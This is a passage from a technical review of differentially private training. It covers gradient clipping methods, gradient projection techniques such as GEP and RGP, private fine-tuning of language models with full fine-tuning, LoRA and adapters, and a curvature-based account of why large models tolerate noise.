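Here η_C controls how fast the threshold moves. For example, if q = 0.5, η_C = 0.2 and 90% of the gradients are below the threshold, C falls by about 8%. One record can change the number of gradients below the threshold by at most 1, so with a batch of thousands, an accurate estimate of the fraction uses only a small share of the privacy budget.

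Quantile tracking keeps C near the gradient lengths but does not remove the clipping bias. In *Understanding Practical Optimization in Machine Learning*, Shulgin (2026) proves that some bias remains at any fixed q, and that changing both the quantile and the step size over time, on a suitable schedule, can remove it. Such a schedule would be hard to replace with a simple rule like "lower C as training goes on". On six federated learning tasks, the thresholds Shulgin plots for fixed quantiles rose in some cases, fell in others, and sometimes changed direction.

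Choosing a method's settings also reveals information, because each trial run uses the private data. Trying five thresholds and keeping the best model reveals more than a single run would. *DP-LAC* (Mehmood, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2019 theorem by Liu and Talwar for choosing privately among trial runs. If each run satisfies pure differential privacy at a given ε, the whole search satisfies it at up to 3ε. A developer who wants a total of 3 would therefore have to run each trial at ε = 1, which requires much more noise than a single run at ε = 3.

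### Automatic clipping

Bu, Wang and colleagues, in *Automatic Clipping*, removed the threshold altogether. Their method replaces each gradient with

$$\frac{g_i}{\lVert g_i\rVert + \gamma}$$

This vector is always shorter than 1, so the sum has a sensitivity of at most 1 and the noise needs a standard deviation of σ. The constant γ preserves some information about the gradient's length. With γ = 0.01, for example, gradients of length 1, 0.01 and 0.001 are rescaled to lengths of 0.99, 0.5 and 0.09. Without γ, all three would be rescaled to length 1.

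Automatic clipping has the same privacy guarantee as ordinary clipping and is as fast. It is close to ordinary clipping with a very small C, so by the learning-rate argument it should reach similar accuracy once the developer has tuned the learning rate. Mehmood and colleagues' experiments fit this prediction. In their seven comparisons with default settings, automatic clipping and a fixed threshold never differed by more than 0.3 percentage points.

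Automatic clipping can also distort the average gradient. With γ = 0.01, it multiplies a gradient of length 0.01 by 50 and one of length 1 by 0.99, which gives much more weight to examples that the model already handles well. Bao and Bindschaedler describe DP-PSAC, a variant by Xia and colleagues that weights gradients differently to keep the result closer to the true average.

### Clipping without storing every gradient

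Clipping also creates a memory problem, because the program must compute the length of each example's gradient before adding the gradients together. A gradient for 125 million parameters takes 0.5 gigabytes at four bytes per entry, so storing one for each example in a batch of 1,000 takes 500 gigabytes.

Lee and Kifer showed in 2020 that the program needs only the length of each example's gradient. It multiplies each example's loss by its clipping factor, min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖), then computes the gradient of the summed losses in the usual way, which gives the sum of the clipped gradients. But their method still built each example's gradient one layer at a time, which takes too much memory for the largest layers of a language model.

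Li and colleagues introduced ghost clipping, which finds the lengths without building those gradients. At each token t, a linear layer receives an input vector aₜ, and the backward pass computes uₜ, the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. The example's gradient for the layer's weights is the sum over tokens of the matrices uₜaₜᵀ. Its squared length is

$$\Bigl\lVert \sum_t u_t a_t^{\top} \Bigr\rVert^2 = \sum_{s}\sum_{t} (u_s \cdot u_t)(a_s \cdot a_t)$$

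For a text of 100 tokens, the right-hand side needs two 100 by 100 tables, or 20,000 numbers in all, while the gradient of a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million entries. The tables grow with the square of the number of tokens, so for this matrix the saving disappears at about 2,900 tokens. Adding the squared gradient lengths over all layers gives ‖gᵢ‖².

Ghost clipping uses almost as little memory as ordinary training, but it needs a second backward pass for each batch. It leaves the noise and the privacy guarantee unchanged, because it computes the same clipped sum.

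### Separate thresholds for each layer

A program can avoid waiting for the full gradient length by giving each layer k its own threshold Cₖ. It can then clip a layer's gradients as soon as the backward pass reaches that layer. The whole clipped gradient has length at most

$$\sqrt{\sum_k C_k^2}$$

and this is the sensitivity that the noise must match. This formula gave the limit of 5.7 for Abadi and colleagues' digit-recognition network. A common choice for a network with K layers is to set every threshold to C/√K, which keeps the total at C and leaves one number to tune.

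The drawback of per-layer clipping is that it clips more. With 100 layers and a total threshold of C = 1, each layer's threshold is 0.1. A gradient of length 1 that lies entirely in one layer would pass unchanged through ordinary clipping, but per-layer clipping cuts it to 0.1. Per-layer clipping can also change the direction of a single example's gradient, because it may shorten the gradient in some layers and not others.

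He et al. (2022) reported that fixed per-layer thresholds tended to do worse than one threshold for the whole gradient, while adaptive per-layer thresholds did as well or better. They also adapted per-layer clipping to fine-tune GPT-3, which is too large to fit on one device. Each device clipped the gradients of its own part of the model, so the devices did not have to combine their gradient lengths. At ε = 1, the fine-tuned GPT-3 did better on a summarization task than the largest GPT-2 model fine-tuned without privacy.

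Per-layer clipping has since become faster. *FlashDP* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) computes, clips and sums gradients in a single program on the graphics processor, which computes each gradient only once. When pretraining a 13-billion-parameter Llama model on four processors, FlashDP ran at 90% of the speed of non-private training. Its accuracy matched that of other per-layer methods.

### Separate scales for each parameter

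With one threshold for the whole gradient or for a layer, every parameter it covers gets equally strong noise. *AdaCliP* (Pichapati, Suresh and colleagues, 2019) instead adapts the scale for each parameter. It subtracts an estimated mean from each gradient, divides entry j by a scale bⱼ, clips the result to length 1 and adds noise. It then multiplies entry j by bⱼ and adds the mean back, so the noise on parameter j has standard deviation σbⱼ instead of σC.

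The rule for the scales is

$$b_j = \sqrt{s_j \sum_k s_k}$$

where sⱼ is the estimated standard deviation of entry j across examples. Squaring and summing the scales shows that the whole noise vector has a length of about σΣsⱼ. Using one scale for all parameters, with the same typical gradient length after rescaling, would give a length of σ√(dΣsⱼ²). The two are equal only if every entry varies by the same amount. If 10,000 out of a million entries vary equally and the rest are constant, separate scales make the noise ten times shorter. This gain comes from changing the shape of the noise, so no choice of a single C could produce it.

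Estimating sⱼ is difficult because the method has to use gradients that already contain noise. DP-MacAdam, a 2026 method, averages these estimates over time, corrects them for the noise, and combines the scaling with Adam. The scales and averages come from gradients that are already private, so they use no extra privacy budget. Tasnim and colleagues, who developed the method, tested it on two small image classifiers with 795,010 and 582,346 parameters.

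On handwritten digits (MNIST), DP-MacAdam was 0.2 to 0.5 percentage points more accurate than DP-Adam. On small colour photographs (CIFAR-10), it was up to 1.2 points better at four noise levels and 1.4 points worse at the highest. AdaCliP did worse than plain DP-SGD in every test, and at the two highest noise levels on CIFAR-10 it was no better than guessing. Pichapati and colleagues had reported that AdaCliP was more accurate than earlier methods, but they had first reduced the dimension of the inputs. All the DP-SGD and DP-Adam runs used C = 1, so the comparison does not show how DP-MacAdam would do against a well-chosen fixed threshold. The tests did not include language models.

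### Adapting C without extra privacy cost

Mehmood and colleagues' DP-LAC is a method for federated learning, in which each participant trains the model on their own device and sends only the change in its weights to a server. The privacy unit is everything one participant contributed, so the clipping threshold C limits the length of a participant's whole update.

1. In the first round, each participant tries several thresholds on their own update, simulates the noise, and finds the one whose loss is closest to the loss without clipping or noise.
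2. Each participant votes for the nearest value on a public list of 27 thresholds. The server adds noise to the vote counts and starts with the most popular value.
3. After that, the server measures the loss on public validation data. Whenever the loss falls, it lowers C by the same percentage. It never raises C.

If the loss falls steadily, the clipping threshold C falls in proportion. This fits the idea that gradients shrink as a model improves, although the thresholds in Shulgin's plots did not always fall.

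Mehmood and colleagues fine-tuned TinyLlama, a model with about a billion parameters, with LoRA on three language tasks split among 1,000 simulated participants. They report an average relative gain of 6.6% over the best earlier method, or about 4 percentage points. Most of the gain comes from SST-2, where the task is to classify film reviews as positive or negative. At ε = 4, DP-LAC reached 78.1% on SST-2, compared with 68.8% for the best alternative and 92.3% without privacy. On QNLI, where the task is to judge whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, the difference at the same ε was 1.2 points.

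The comparison depends partly on how Mehmood and colleagues counted tuning against the privacy budget. They gave the other methods only ε/3 per run, because those methods have settings to tune, and gave DP-LAC the full ε. This is a reasonable way to account for a private search, but a developer who already had a good threshold from public data would not need that search. DP-LAC also relies on public validation data. When they replaced these data with private loss measurements, its accuracy on SST-2 at ε = 2 fell from 67.7% to 55.0%, below the 57.9% of a tuned fixed threshold.

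*SlaClip* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) needs neither validation data nor a separate measurement. A gradient shorter than the threshold C leaves some of the permitted length unused. If C = 1 and a gradient has length 0.6, the program can attach extra entries with a combined length of up to 0.8, since 0.6² + 0.8² = 1. SlaClip uses a few such entries to encode how far the gradient falls below the threshold. The extended vector still has length at most C, so the usual noise protects it with no additional privacy loss.

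When summed, the extra entries give a noisy estimate of how many gradients fall below each of several lengths. In a batch of 1,000 with σ = 1 and five extra entries, the error in each estimated fraction is typically well under one percentage point. SlaClip uses the fractions near zero and near C to set the next threshold, and changes its target as the mix of gradient lengths changes. Zou and colleagues report that it was the best or second-best private method in every setting of their main comparison and was less sensitive to the initial threshold.

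### How well the gains replicate

Bao and Bindschaedler repeated experiments from eleven papers that had claimed state-of-the-art results in private training on images. Their results were consistent with the original reports for all eleven. When they changed the dataset or the network, only seven of the methods fully delivered the claimed improvements.

Automatic clipping reached 98.14% accuracy on handwritten digits, compared with 98.15% for a fixed threshold, and 86.72% on pictures of clothing, compared with 86.65%. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the learning-rate argument predicts equal accuracy. Automatic clipping did make tuning easier, which was its stated purpose.

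They also tested mixed ghost clipping, a later version of the memory-saving method, because its paper had reported record accuracy. With one pretrained image model it made no significant difference, and with another its accuracy was 95.05%, compared with 97.34% for basic clipping. Mixed ghost clipping computes the same clipped sum as basic clipping and should not change accuracy, so the difference probably comes from the software or the settings. The record accuracy may have come from the pretrained models rather than the clipping, since the paper had not tested the two separately.

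Small gains are hard to establish because accuracy varies so much between private training runs. Bao and Bindschaedler trained one network 500 times on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8, changing only the random seed, and its accuracy ranged from 64.1% to 68.6%. They then simulated a researcher who runs a method ten times, keeps the best three runs, and compares them with three random runs of the same method. With privacy, 36% to 40% of the simulations showed a false improvement under a common rule of thumb, which requires the gap between the averages to exceed the two standard deviations combined. Under a paired t-test, 15% to 19% did.

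DP-LAC's accuracies are averages of three runs and seem to vary a good deal. The method reached 84.4% in one experiment and 78.1% in another, both starting from C = 8 on SST-2 at ε = 4. The largest gains may be real, but differences of one or two points could be due to chance.

### Separating the effect of clipping from the effect of noise

Private training can do worse than ordinary training because of clipping, noise or both. Dadsetan and Rudzicz (*Re-examining low-rank adaptation for private LLM fine-tuning*, 2025) separated the two effects by training with clipping alone and then repeating the run with noise. They used LoRA to fine-tune RoBERTa-base, a language model with about 125 million parameters, on SST-2. They compared fixed clipping thresholds of 0.1, 1 and 10, and automatic clipping with γ = 0.01.

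In this test, the noise mostly delayed learning. In all four settings, the runs with noise had a higher validation loss at every checkpoint from step 50 to step 400, but the gap was largest at step 50 or 100 and then narrowed. At C = 10, the final losses were similar.

The threshold also affected the accuracy of the noisy runs. After 100 steps, all four models were still at 50.9%, which is close to guessing. After 150 steps, accuracy was 89.9% at C = 0.1, 89.5% at C = 1 and 89.3% with automatic clipping, but still 50.9% at C = 10. One would expect similar results at 0.1 and 1 if both thresholds clipped nearly every gradient. Training would be slower at C = 10 if many gradients were shorter than 10, because raising the threshold would then increase the noise more than the signal.

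Dadsetan and Rudzicz caution that these runs do not show noise to be the main cause of the differences in final performance, because clipping may also contribute. With some other combinations of model and dataset, a substantial gap remained between the noisy and clipping-only runs at the end. Even a temporary delay is a problem in private training, because extra steps require either a larger σ or a larger ε.

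## From compressed gradients to training every weight (2020–2022)

A better clipping threshold does not change the factor √d in the length of the noise, so in 2020, researchers who wanted to train larger private models focused on reducing d. In *Bypassing the Ambient Dimension*, Zhou, Wu and Banerjee (2020) warned that the dependence on d could be a barrier for models with many more parameters than training records, and that no algorithm avoids it in the worst case. But training a neural network might not be the worst case, because its gradients mostly lie in a small number of directions.

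### Projecting gradients onto public directions

Those directions are hard to find without using private data. At each step, Zhou and colleagues' method computes gradients on about 100 public examples and finds their k main directions. It then adds the usual noise to the private gradient and keeps only the component that lies in those k directions. Deleting the rest is post-processing, so the privacy guarantee stays the same. The length of the noise falls from σC√d/B to σC√k/B. But the method also deletes any part of the private gradient outside the k directions, and this error recurs at every step.

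*Do Not Let Privacy Overbill Utility* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced gradient embedding perturbation (GEP), which keeps the part of each gradient that projection would delete. A training step works as follows.

1. Compute the current model's gradients on 2,000 public images and find the k directions that account for most of them. In the main experiments, k was between 500 and 2,000.
2. Split each private gradient into an embedding, which is the k numbers describing its component in those directions, and a residual, which is everything else and still has d entries.
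3. Clip the embedding to length S₁ and the residual to a smaller length S₂.
4. Sum the embeddings and the residuals separately, and add noise to each sum in proportion to its threshold.
5. Convert the noisy embedding back into a vector with d entries, add the noisy residual, and update the model.

The public images can come from a different source than the private ones, and their labels can be random. In a linear model trained with squared error, for example, the gradient for each example is a multiple of its input features, and the label affects only the size and sign of that multiple. Images with random labels can therefore still be used to find the right directions.

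If the public directions capture most of each gradient, the residuals are short and S₂ can be low. Before division by the batch size, the whole noise vector has a length of about

$$\sigma\sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{S_1^2\,k + S_2^2\,d}$$

The factor √2 arises because one record now affects two sums. With d = 270,000, k = 1,000, S₁ = 10 and S₂ = 2, the noise has length about 1,540σ, compared with 5,200σ for DP-SGD with C = 10. GEP's noise still grows with √d, as Zhou and colleagues pointed out, but from a much lower level.

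On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8, GEP trained a 20-layer network to 74.9% accuracy, compared with 56.4% for DP-SGD and 90.4% without privacy. When Yu and colleagues left out the residual, which makes the method similar to Zhou and colleagues', accuracy was 63.0%, so most of GEP's gain over DP-SGD depended on keeping the residual. Yu and colleagues did not prove a better bound than DP-SGD's for convex losses, because their bound includes the length of the longest residual, which they had no good way to limit.

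GEP was also impractical for language models. It has to store at least k full gradients to find the public directions, which takes too much memory for models that large.

### Reparametrized gradient perturbation

Much of the same team solved the memory problem a few months later in *Large Scale Private Learning via Low-rank Reparametrization* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021). Their method, reparametrized gradient perturbation (RGP), never computes an example's full gradient and needs no public data. It treats each weight matrix W separately.

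1. Take the total change in W since training began and find its r main column directions and r main row directions. Store them in two thin matrices, L and R. The change in W comes from updates that are already private, so using it again costs no privacy. During a warm-up phase, use W itself instead.
2. Write W as LR + (W − LR) and treat the part in brackets as a constant. The model's output stays the same, but the program now computes each example's gradient only for L and R.
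3. Clip these small gradients, sum them and add noise.
4. Combine the noisy gradients ∇_L and ∇_R into an update for the whole of W:

$$\nabla_L R + L\,\nabla_R - L L^{\top}\nabla_L R$$

Without noise or clipping, this formula gives exactly the part of W's gradient that lies in the chosen row and column directions. The last term subtracts the overlap between the other two.

For a 768 by 768 matrix with r = 8, L and R together have 12,288 entries, compared with 589,824 in W. At the same clipping threshold, the noise vector is about one-seventh as long. RGP resembles LoRA, but it chooses new thin matrices at every step and updates all of W.

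RGP works only if each matrix's gradient is concentrated in a few directions and those directions persist. Yu and colleagues checked both conditions on BERT, a Google language model with 110 million parameters. The gradients stayed close to low-rank throughout fine-tuning, and the main directions from one pass over the data still captured the gradient well in the next.

Yu and colleagues then fine-tuned BERT on four classification tasks at ε = 8. The average accuracy was 83.9% with RGP, 65.7% with DP-SGD on all the weights, and 88.7% without privacy. DP-SGD was only slightly more accurate than non-private training of the final layer alone, which reached 64.2%. They concluded that high-dimensional noise had overwhelmed the gradient.

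Their test of RGP with random directions in place of the learned ones fits that explanation poorly. On CIFAR-10, random directions did worse than DP-SGD, at 51.0% compared with 55.9%, but on BERT, random directions did 14 points better. BERT is a much larger model, so the noise could account for some of this reversal. Something could also have been wrong with the DP-SGD runs on BERT, and four months later another team found a problem with them.

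### Early doubts about dimension

By then there was already evidence that accuracy did not depend on d alone. Tramèr and Boneh (2020), in *Differentially Private Learning Needs Better Features (or Much More Data)*, compared neural networks trained on raw pixels to simple classifiers that used a fixed set of image filters, which required no training. At ε = 3 on CIFAR-10, a linear classifier on the filtered images reached 67.0% accuracy, while the best network trained on pixels reached 59.2%.

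The number of parameters could not explain this. On handwritten digits, the linear classifier had about 40,000 parameters and the network 26,000, yet the classifier was more accurate. On CIFAR-10 the network was larger, but cutting it from 551,000 parameters to 168,000 made little difference.

Tramèr and Boneh found that learning speed was a better explanation. DP-SGD needs small steps so that the noise averages out. At a low learning rate, their models learned about equally fast with and without noise, and the models with good features learned much faster than the others. Noise did harm mainly by ruling out large steps, which is a serious problem only for a model that has a lot to learn.

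A network can also get good features from public data. Tramèr and Boneh took a network pretrained on unlabelled photographs and used plain DP-SGD to train a linear classifier on its output. The classifier reached 92.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2, compared with 95% without privacy. GEP, which trained a network from scratch, reached 59.7% at the same ε. The comparison is uneven because GEP used only 2,000 public images, far fewer than the pretrained network had learned from. Tramèr and Boneh also trained only the final layer, so they did not show whether DP-SGD could update every weight of a large pretrained network.

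### Full fine-tuning of language models

Li and colleagues, including Tramèr, answered that question in October 2021. They trained all the weights of BERT and RoBERTa models on four classification tasks with about 67,000 to 390,000 examples each. They did the same with GPT-2 models on three generation tasks, E2E, DART and Persona-Chat. In E2E, the model turns a table of facts about a restaurant into a sentence. DART has more varied tables, mostly from Wikipedia, and in Persona-Chat the model continues a conversation in character.

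They used ε of 3 and 8 and compared models of different sizes within each family. To avoid favouring the large models, they tuned the settings on the smallest model in each family and reused them for the others. The larger pretrained models did better on every task.

The table gives accuracy in percent at ε = 8. RoBERTa-large has 355 million parameters, almost three times as many as RoBERTa-base. The QQP task is to decide whether two questions mean the same thing. "Infilling" means that Li and colleagues rephrased the task as filling in a missing word.

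| Model and method | MNLI | QQP | QNLI | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-base, RGP | 80.5 | 85.5 | 87.2 | 91.6 |
| RoBERTa-base, full fine-tuning | 83.3 | 86.2 | 84.8 | 85.9 |
| RoBERTa-base, full fine-tuning with infilling | 83.2 | 86.1 | 87.9 | 92.1 |
| RoBERTa-large, RGP | 86.1 | 86.7 | 90.0 | 93.0 |
| RoBERTa-large, full fine-tuning | 86.3 | 87.5 | 89.4 | 90.9 |
| RoBERTa-large, full fine-tuning with infilling | 87.0 | 87.5 | 91.1 | 93.8 |

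Full fine-tuning beat RGP on all four tasks only with infilling. Without it, RGP was ahead on QNLI and SST-2 at both model sizes. Infilling also raised RGP's accuracy on QNLI from 84.1% to 87.2% in a separate test with RoBERTa-base. The results therefore show that adding noise to every weight is about as good as compressing the gradient, but not that it is better. Even that finding contradicted what most researchers expected.

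The E2E results compare several ways of training GPT-2 using BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely the generated text matches human-written references. Prefix-tuning keeps the model's weights fixed and trains extra vectors that the model processes before the text.

| Method | Trained parameters | ε = 3 | ε = 8 | No privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 125 million | 61.5 | 63.2 | 69.5 |
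| LoRA, rank 4 | 0.15 million | 58.2 | 63.4 | 69.7 |
| RGP | depends on the rank | 58.5 | 58.5 | 68.3 |
| Prefix-tuning | about 10 million | 47.8 | 49.3 | 68.8 |
| Full training from random weights | 125 million | 15.5 | 24.2 | 65.7 |

At ε = 8, LoRA and full fine-tuning perform almost equally well, although full fine-tuning trains over 800 times as many parameters, and prefix-tuning scores 14 points below both. Performance therefore isn't determined by d. If it were, LoRA would come first, prefix-tuning second and full fine-tuning well behind.

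Li and colleagues also asked people to rate replies on Persona-Chat from 1 to 5. DialoGPT-medium, a version of GPT-2 trained on Reddit conversations, scored 3.09 at ε = 8 and 3.26 without privacy, a difference well within the margin of error. On this task, LoRA-style methods often produced stray characters, even without privacy, unless the researchers also trained the layers that convert words to vectors and back.

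### The bug in earlier experiments

Li and colleagues examined the RGP paper's code to find out why full fine-tuning had done so badly there. The cause was an error in how the code combined clipping with mixed-precision training.

Mixed-precision training speeds up computation by storing many numbers in 16 bits instead of 32. Very small gradients then round to zero. To prevent this, the program multiplies the loss by a large factor K before computing gradients and divides the gradients by K afterwards. It also adjusts K during training.

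Private training clips gradients and adds noise between the multiplication and the division, when every gradient is K times too long. A correct program clips at KC and multiplies the noise by K. The faulty program clipped at C and added ordinary noise. After the division by K, this was equivalent to DP-SGD with a clipping threshold of C/K. The error shrank the gradients enormously but did not weaken the privacy guarantee.

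Adam should cancel this shrinkage if it stays constant. But K varied during training, so Adam's running averages mixed gradients on different scales. The constant γ in Adam's formula also stayed fixed while everything else shrank. Either effect could have disrupted training, but Li and colleagues did not test which one mattered. After they fixed the error, the RGP code's results for full fine-tuning on SST-2 were similar to their own.

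Yu and colleagues added a note to the RGP paper acknowledging that DP-SGD does better with large batches and full precision. They reported that RGP improves under those conditions too.

### Adapters and LoRA under privacy

Da Yu, the lead author of the GEP and RGP papers, also led the other influential paper of October 2021, *Differentially Private Fine-Tuning of Language Models*. Yu and colleagues froze the pretrained weights and trained only a small number of added parameters with DP-SGD. They tested LoRA and adapters, small trainable layers inserted between the frozen ones.

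With RoBERTa-large at ε = 6.7, LoRA averaged 90.3% accuracy on the same four classification tasks while training fewer than 1% as many parameters as the model contains. Adapters averaged 89.7%, RGP 88.9% and non-private full fine-tuning 93.4%. On MNLI, private training lowered accuracy by 4.1 points for RoBERTa-base but only 2.4 for RoBERTa-large.

Their own full private fine-tuning of RoBERTa-base averaged just 68.5%. After reading Li and colleagues' work, they attributed this to half-precision arithmetic and poor settings. They then reran LoRA and adapters in full precision with larger batches, and both improved by about one point. With these changes, LoRA averaged 91.3% on RoBERTa-large, compared with 88.6% for full fine-tuning. They took the latter figure from Li and colleagues' runs without infilling. The runs with infilling averaged 89.9%, which halves the gap.

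Yu and colleagues also fine-tuned four sizes of GPT-2 with LoRA, at ε = 6.0 on E2E and 6.8 on DART. The table gives BLEU scores. The trained parameter counts follow from the models' layer sizes, since LoRA had rank 4 on two matrices in each layer.

| Model | All parameters | Trained parameters | E2E, private | E2E, non-private | DART, private | DART, non-private |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-Small | 117 million | 0.15 million | 63.8 | – | 38.5 | – |
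| GPT-2-Medium | 345 million | 0.39 million | 65.5 | 70.4 | 42.0 | 47.1 |
| GPT-2-Large | 774 million | 0.74 million | 66.7 | 70.4 | 43.1 | 47.5 |
| GPT-2-XL | 1.5 billion | 1.2 million | 66.1 | 69.4 | 43.8 | 48.1 |

On DART, the larger models scored higher, and private training lowered their scores slightly less. On E2E, scores levelled off between Large and XL, both with and without privacy.

Yu and colleagues concluded that larger models keep more of their performance under privacy, but their perplexity results on E2E don't show this advantage. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss per token, so the logarithm of the ratio of two perplexities is the difference in loss. Privacy raised the loss by about 0.23 for Medium, Large and XL alike, so by this measure the noise hurt the larger models as much as the smaller ones.

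### What made private fine-tuning work

Batch size was one of the most important settings in Li and colleagues' experiments. With a fixed number of steps, larger batches almost always gave better models. Li and colleagues explained this with σn/B, which they called the effective noise multiplier. Multiplying it by C/n gives the noise-batch ratio σC/B, so for a given dataset and clipping threshold, both fall in proportion as batches grow.

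Most developers instead have a fixed computing budget, which limits how many examples they can process. Larger batches mean fewer steps, so each step has to make more progress. With GPT-2 on E2E at ε = 3, Li and colleagues got their best scores, around 62 BLEU, by combining large batches with high learning rates. Small batches with low learning rates, which are usual in ordinary fine-tuning, did considerably worse.

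Tramèr and Boneh had suggested that performance stays about the same if the learning rate changes in proportion to the batch size. Li and colleagues found that this rule fails for batches smaller than about 1/256 of the dataset. The rule assumes that σ shrinks with the square root of the batch size, but for very small batches σ stays well above what this scaling predicts. A batch of 32 from a dataset of 40,000 records is small enough for the rule to fail.

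Li and colleagues' high learning rates are compatible with Tramèr and Boneh's finding that DP-SGD needs small steps, because the two papers used different baselines. Tramèr and Boneh compared runs with and without noise that used the same clipping, while Li and colleagues compared private training with the usual fine-tuning recipes, which already have very low learning rates. Adam also needs a higher learning rate because the noise shrinks the useful part of its steps.

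Li and colleagues also made the task resemble pretraining. To classify a film review, developers normally add a new layer with random weights and train the model to output a label. Li and colleagues instead added "It was" and a blank to the end of the review, and compared the probabilities the model assigned to "great" and "terrible" in the blank. RoBERTa was pretrained entirely on predicting missing words, so it had less to learn.

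This raised RoBERTa-base's accuracy on SST-2 from 85.9% to 92.1% at ε = 8, but made almost no difference on MNLI and QQP, which have over five times as many examples. Better label words also improved accuracy by one to two points in private training, but had no significant effect without privacy.

LoRA seems less sensitive to settings. Yu and colleagues varied the clipping threshold from 0.1 to 10 and the batch size from 200 to 4,000 while fine-tuning RoBERTa-base on SST-2, keeping the number of steps fixed. The best and worst results differed by only two points.

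### Does the number of parameters still matter?

The strongest evidence that d alone does not determine performance comes from Li and colleagues' E2E experiments, which compared pretrained and randomly initialized GPT-2. Both runs trained 125 million parameters at ε = 8. Training with differential privacy lowered the BLEU score by 6 points for the pretrained model and by 41 for the randomly initialized one.

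Their dialogue experiments support the same conclusion. GPT-2-medium and DialoGPT-medium are the same size, but only DialoGPT had been trained on conversations. At ε = 8, GPT-2-medium had a perplexity of 19.3 and DialoGPT-medium 16.8. Privacy raised perplexity by 3.9 for GPT-2-medium and 2.5 for DialoGPT-medium.

The comparisons between model sizes are harder to interpret because the larger models were better to begin with. Without privacy, RoBERTa-large is 2.6 points more accurate on MNLI than RoBERTa-base. A larger model could therefore be more accurate under privacy even if its extra parameters made the noise more harmful. Separating the two effects would require models of different sizes that perform equally well without privacy, and neither paper had such a pair. Li and colleagues acknowledged that their result on size depends on which pretrained models they used.

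The number of trained parameters, d, also varied only modestly. GPT-2-large has about six times as many parameters as GPT-2, so in full fine-tuning its noise vector is about 2.5 times as long. Yu and colleagues' largest GPT-2 was 13 times the size of their smallest, but with LoRA the number of trained parameters grew only eightfold, so the noise vector was about 2.9 times as long.

One of Yu and colleagues' experiments shows how an increase of that size affects accuracy when the model stays the same. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large with LoRA at several values of ε. On MNLI, lowering ε from 6.7 to 1 raised σ from 0.65 to 1.88, which made the noise vector 2.9 times as long, and accuracy fell from 87.8% to 86.8%. On SST-2, the noise vector became four times as long, and accuracy fell from 95.3% to 93.1%.

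These losses are small. On MNLI, the one-point loss is less than the 2.6-point gap between RoBERTa-large and RoBERTa-base without privacy. That would explain why the larger model did better, since its better pretraining helped more than the extra noise hurt. It also suggests that a larger model could do worse than a smaller one if d grew much faster than the quality of the model.

LoRA's lead over full fine-tuning is consistent with this. For RoBERTa-large, the noise vector in full fine-tuning is about ten times as long as in LoRA at the same σ, C and B. Full fine-tuning's average accuracy was 1.4 to 2.7 points lower, depending on whether it used infilling. The runs differed in other ways too, and full fine-tuning did better on E2E at ε = 3. Still, neither paper shows that extra parameters do no harm.

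The dependence on pretraining also limits where these results apply. The privacy guarantee covers only the fine-tuning records, and Li and colleagues note that public pretraining corpora can contain personal information. An organisation whose documents differ greatly from anything in the pretraining data may lose more performance than these benchmarks suggest.

Neither team could explain why noise with a much larger norm than the gradient did so little damage. Yu and colleagues called this an intriguing theoretical question, and theorists soon began studying the effective dimension of fine-tuning to answer it.

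### How the results have held up

These results came from 2021 models. The largest model either team trained privately had 1.5 billion parameters, and it was trained only through LoRA. Yu and colleagues suggested that the models they called large might still be small, and that beyond some size the noise could outweigh the benefits.

The main finding also held for at least one much larger model. In 2022, He et al. used differential privacy to fine-tune a GPT-3 model with over 100 times as many parameters as GPT-2-XL. As in the earlier comparisons, the larger model also had better pretraining.

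The advice about settings is still relevant. In 2026, Noor and colleagues trained models with settings carried over from non-private runs, and these lost 13 and 31 points on MNLI. RoBERTa-large, a much older and smaller model, lost only 2.4 points in 2021. The settings are a more likely cause than the slightly stricter ε in 2026 (5 instead of 6.7), because Yu and colleagues lost only about one more point at ε = 1. However, Noor and colleagues did not rerun the experiment with larger batches to check. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 address the open question about size more directly by comparing models under a fixed privacy budget.

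## Why large models can tolerate the noise (2014–2025)

The length of the noise vector measures how far the noise moves the parameters in one step, not how much that movement raises the loss. If a model's loss hardly changes when its parameters move in most directions, noise much longer than the gradient may raise the loss only slightly.

### One noisy step

Close to a minimum θ*, a smooth loss is approximately quadratic:

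$$L(\theta) = \tfrac{1}{2}(\theta-\theta^*)^{\top} H\,(\theta-\theta^*)$$

H is the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's curvatures. Its eigenvalues h₁, h₂, …, h_d are the curvatures along d perpendicular directions. The loss rises steeply along a direction with high curvature and stays level along one with zero curvature. The curvatures sum to the trace of H, written tr(H).

A noisy step subtracts η(g + z) from the parameters, where η is the learning rate, g is the gradient and z is the noise. Let s be the standard deviation of the noise on each parameter, which is the noise-batch ratio σC/B. For a quadratic loss, the following expansion is exact:

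$$L(\theta-\eta g-\eta z) = L(\theta-\eta g) \;-\; \eta\, z^{\top}\nabla L(\theta-\eta g) \;+\; \tfrac{\eta^2}{2}\, z^{\top} H z$$

The middle term averages to zero because z is as likely to point one way as the opposite way. In the last term, each direction contributes its curvature times s² on average. The expected loss after the step is therefore

$$L(\theta-\eta g) + \tfrac{\eta^2}{2}\, s^2\, \mathrm{tr}(H)$$

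The number of parameters matters only through tr(H). In the worked example, s = 0.001, d = 7 billion, and the noise had length 84. If every curvature is 1, then s²·tr(H) is 7,000. If the kth curvature is 1/k², the trace is about 1.6 however many parameters the model has, so s²·tr(H) is under 0.000002, even though the noise vector is just as long.

This difference determines how large a step the developer can take. Suppose the gradient has length 1 and points along a direction of curvature 1. Without noise, the best learning rate is 1, and one step lowers the loss by 0.5. Noise barely changes either number when the curvatures are 1/k², but it cuts both to about 1/7,000 of their noiseless values when the curvatures are equal. This matches Tramèr and Boneh's finding that noise does harm mainly by ruling out large steps.

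### Noise over many steps

Flat directions have a drawback that one step doesn't reveal. Nothing pulls the parameters back along them, so the noise keeps accumulating.

In a direction with curvature h, the loss caused by noise at first grows by about ½hη²s² per step. Eventually the pull towards the minimum balances the fresh noise, and this loss levels off at about ηs²/4, whatever the curvature. A sharp direction reaches that level quickly, while a very flat one may never reach it during training. After T steps, the total over all directions is roughly

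$$\frac{\eta s^2}{4}\,\sum_{k=1}^{d} \min(1,\; 2\eta T h_k)$$

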